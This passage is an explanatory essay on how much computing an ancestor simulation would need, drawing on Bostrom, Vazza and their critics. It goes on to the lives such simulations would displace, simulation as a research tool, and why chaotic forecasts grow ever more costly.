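At the same growth rate, and with the simulation running at normal speed, the computers in a simulated society like ours would need the whole planet-sized machine within 46 years. Bostrom expects simulators to prevent this by limiting how much computing power a simulated civilisation can use, or by ending the simulation.

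Nobody has worked out how to find the necessary shortcuts. Bostrom leaves the task to superintelligent AI, which would invent details as people looked for them and read their brains to predict where they would look next. It could correct mistakes by editing memories or by rerunning the simulation from a saved point. His estimate doesn't include the computing needed for any of this. If watching a brain took as much computing as running it, the total would only double, but a mistake that thousands of people had recorded could be much harder to correct.

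### Simulating all the physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated what a simulation would need without such shortcuts. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the most information that a region of space can hold. For a region of radius R that contains energy E, this is

**bits = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)**

Vazza calculated the minimum energy needed to set up the simulation by multiplying the number of bits by the Landauer limit at the present temperature of the sky.

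| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 10⁷⁵ | The mass of 140,000 Suns, turned into energy |
| The Earth, in less detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

The finest detail, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the Planck length, far below anything physicists can measure. Vazza based the coarser one on neutrinos, particles that can pass right through the Earth. Quantum mechanics gives every particle a wavelength, which is shorter at higher energies. The most energetic neutrinos detected so far have a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres, and a simulation with detail coarser than that could not reproduce them.

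The less detailed Earth would be easy to set up but extremely slow to run. Light crosses its smallest detail in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second needs about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. Vazza assumed that the simulators have a black hole for a computer, just over a nanometre in radius and about as fast as physics allows. One simulated second would still take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (The paper prints 14 million for the lower figure, which doesn't match its own value in seconds.)

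Perhaps the program could use time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest time anyone has measured in a laboratory. A simulated second would then take a few hours at most to compute, but the computer would need 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ watts. The brightest quasars, among the most luminous objects known, give off about 10⁴⁰ watts.

Reversible computing would weaken the energy estimates, which depend on erasing information, but not the time estimates. Vazza argues that some erasure is unavoidable, which is true of error correction but not of operations such as AND. Slowness alone wouldn't rule out a simulation, because the people inside wouldn't notice it, but simulating an 80-year life would take at least three million billion years.

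Vazza's results are strong evidence that a computer in a universe like ours could not simulate all of the Earth's physics down to the neutrino scale. Vazza also tried a million random combinations of physical constants and found that a computer in a universe with very different constants might be able to.

### What people can check

Bostrom replies that critics who assume a complete simulation "miss the point", because only what people notice has to look right. Vazza accepts that physics sets no obvious limit on simulating a single brain and feeding it a detailed hallucination. But he thinks a world shared by many people would soon need a detailed model of the whole Earth, once they started doing experiments and comparing results.

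Edge and Brown (2026) replied in the journal that had published Vazza's paper with a commentary titled *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They object that Vazza asserts this escalation without demonstrating it, and argue that a shared world only needs to give consistent answers wherever somebody looks. Vazza (2026) stood by the paper and joked that the two sides could go on forever telling each other that they had missed the point.

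The two approaches give figures about 65 orders of magnitude apart. The senses of eight billion people take in at most 8 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, while Vazza's less detailed Earth has to update about 4 × 10⁸² bits for each simulated second. Nobody knows where between these figures the requirement for a convincing shared world would fall.

Neutrinos are a weak reason for choosing the higher figure. People see only the detector's readings, and a program could invent readings with the right statistics without simulating the rock the neutrinos crossed. Physicists do much the same when they test their detectors. Faking an experiment is harder if nobody can know the right result without doing the full calculation and people can check that result another way. Edge and Brown mention a proof by Ringel and Kovrizhin that simulating a few hundred electrons can take more memory than all the atoms in the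 observable universe could provide. The proof covers only certain quantum systems and ordinary computers, and Bostrom points out that simulators could use quantum computers. Still, a simulator can take fewer shortcuts when people can check more such results, so a simulation needs more computing power as its inhabitants' science improves.

### Lives that would not be lived

An ancestor simulation would use a tiny share of a planet-sized computer, but the same computing could run other minds. At equal detail, simulating a person takes as much computing as running a new digital mind, so each simulated life displaces about one other. One ancestor simulation displaces 100 billion lives, or five trillion years of life, which today's population would take 625 years to live. A millionth of the machine, set aside permanently, could simulate about two million histories a year at the high estimate,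 displacing 2 × 10¹⁷ lives each year.

Simulating one past life may displace more than one new mind, because a replay of history needs realistic surroundings, while new minds could live in a simpler world. Simulators could save computing by running only a few people in full and filling the rest of the world with what Bostrom calls "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the full people notice nothing odd. He thinks it's unclear how much this would save, or whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. If a shadow-person took 1 percent of the computing of a full person, one full person and 150 shadow-people would use as much computing as 2.5 minds. If the simulation had to include eight billion shadow-people, that one life would displace 80 million others.

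An owner of computing power who wanted only to create as many lives as possible would lose little by replaying history. But the simulated people would suffer history's famines and plagues, and the owner could give new minds better lives instead. Bostrom considers whether advanced civilisations might ban ancestor simulations because of the suffering in them, though he doubts that creating a human race is wrong.

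He also suggests that few may want to run them. Such a civilisation might learn nothing from replaying its past, and if it wanted entertainment, it could get pleasure with far fewer resources by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. An owner short of computing power could give up these simulations without becoming less able to acquire more of it.

### Simulation as a research tool

Simulation can also help to design better computers, so it may yield more computing power than it uses. It was central to Vinge's argument for runaway progress. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. People can imagine the results of a change before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected another such speed-up once computers could run these "what-if's" much faster than brains can.

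In the 1998 debate, Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years even though brains ran no faster, and that faster computers had not sped it up much since. Yudkowsky answered that faster computers had made no difference because they weren't intelligent. He expected progress to keep pace with their speed once they were, as long as solving problems was the main bottleneck or physical tools could work just as fast.

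That condition is very demanding. If simulation can replace a share p of the time that a project takes, and does that part s times faster, then

**speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)**

Even infinitely fast simulation can at most double the speed of a project if half the work still has to happen in the real world, or speed it up tenfold if a tenth does. Within those limits, simulation can be well worth the computing it uses. By the rule for redesign work, a simulation that used 1 percent of the pool for a month and made the whole pool 1 percent more productive would recover its computing in another month.

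Most of Bostrom's shortcuts would be useless for research. A bridge in an ancestor simulation only has to look sound to the people who cross it, but an engineer needs to know whether a real one would stand. Editing people's memories would spoil a study of how societies behave. Suppose researchers wanted to estimate, with a standard error of one percentage point, how often civilisations like ours destroy themselves. If about half of them did, the researchers would need 2,500 independent histories. Simulating these histories, with 250 trillion people living in them, would take the planet-sized machine less than a twentieth of a second at full power.

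Research on minds raises a similar problem, because running a new kind of mind may be the only reliable way to find out how it behaves. Testing a thousand designs for a year each would then use as much computing as running a thousand new minds for a year.

### Forecasts that could always be longer

Redesign work runs out when nothing is left to improve, but a forecast can always look further ahead. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Ćirković and Radujkov note that predictions of such systems fail after a certain time however advanced the computer, and that this time depends on how much information it can process. If errors double every τ days, then

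**length of forecast = τ × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ error at the start)**

If errors in a forecast double every τ days, a forecaster has to halve the initial error to look τ days further ahead. If the error shrinks in proportion to the spacing of the grid, this takes 16 times as much computing and eight times as many measurements.

If errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead takes a million times as much computing, and forecasting twenty days further takes a trillion times as much. Moving from all of today's AI chips to a swarm that used the Sun's whole output at the Landauer limit would extend the forecast by only 38 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because small eddies in the air change faster than large ones, so errors grow faster on a finer grid.

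Errors also grow in simulations of the past. A simulation of ancient Rome that started from incomplete records would soon drift from what happened and show only a possible history, unless the simulators kept correcting it to fit other records.

Demand for forecasts may therefore have no natural ceiling, but that doesn't mean forecasters would use every computer they could get. They would stop when looking further ahead cost more than it was worth. If each extra day of forecast is worth v, the best amount to spend on computing is

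**spending = v × τ / ln 16**

With errors that double every two days, this is about 0.7 times the value of a day. The formula doesn't include the price of computing, so if computing became a thousand times cheaper, forecasters would spend the same amount and use a thousand times as much.

Rivalry could push traders and generals to spend more on computing, because each gains by seeing further ahead than an opponent and so has a reason to match whatever the opponent buys. Opponents are also harder to predict than the weather, because they react to forecasts. A forecaster generally needs either a shortcut or a faster computer to work out what another computer will decide before it does, and only one of two rivals can have the faster computer.
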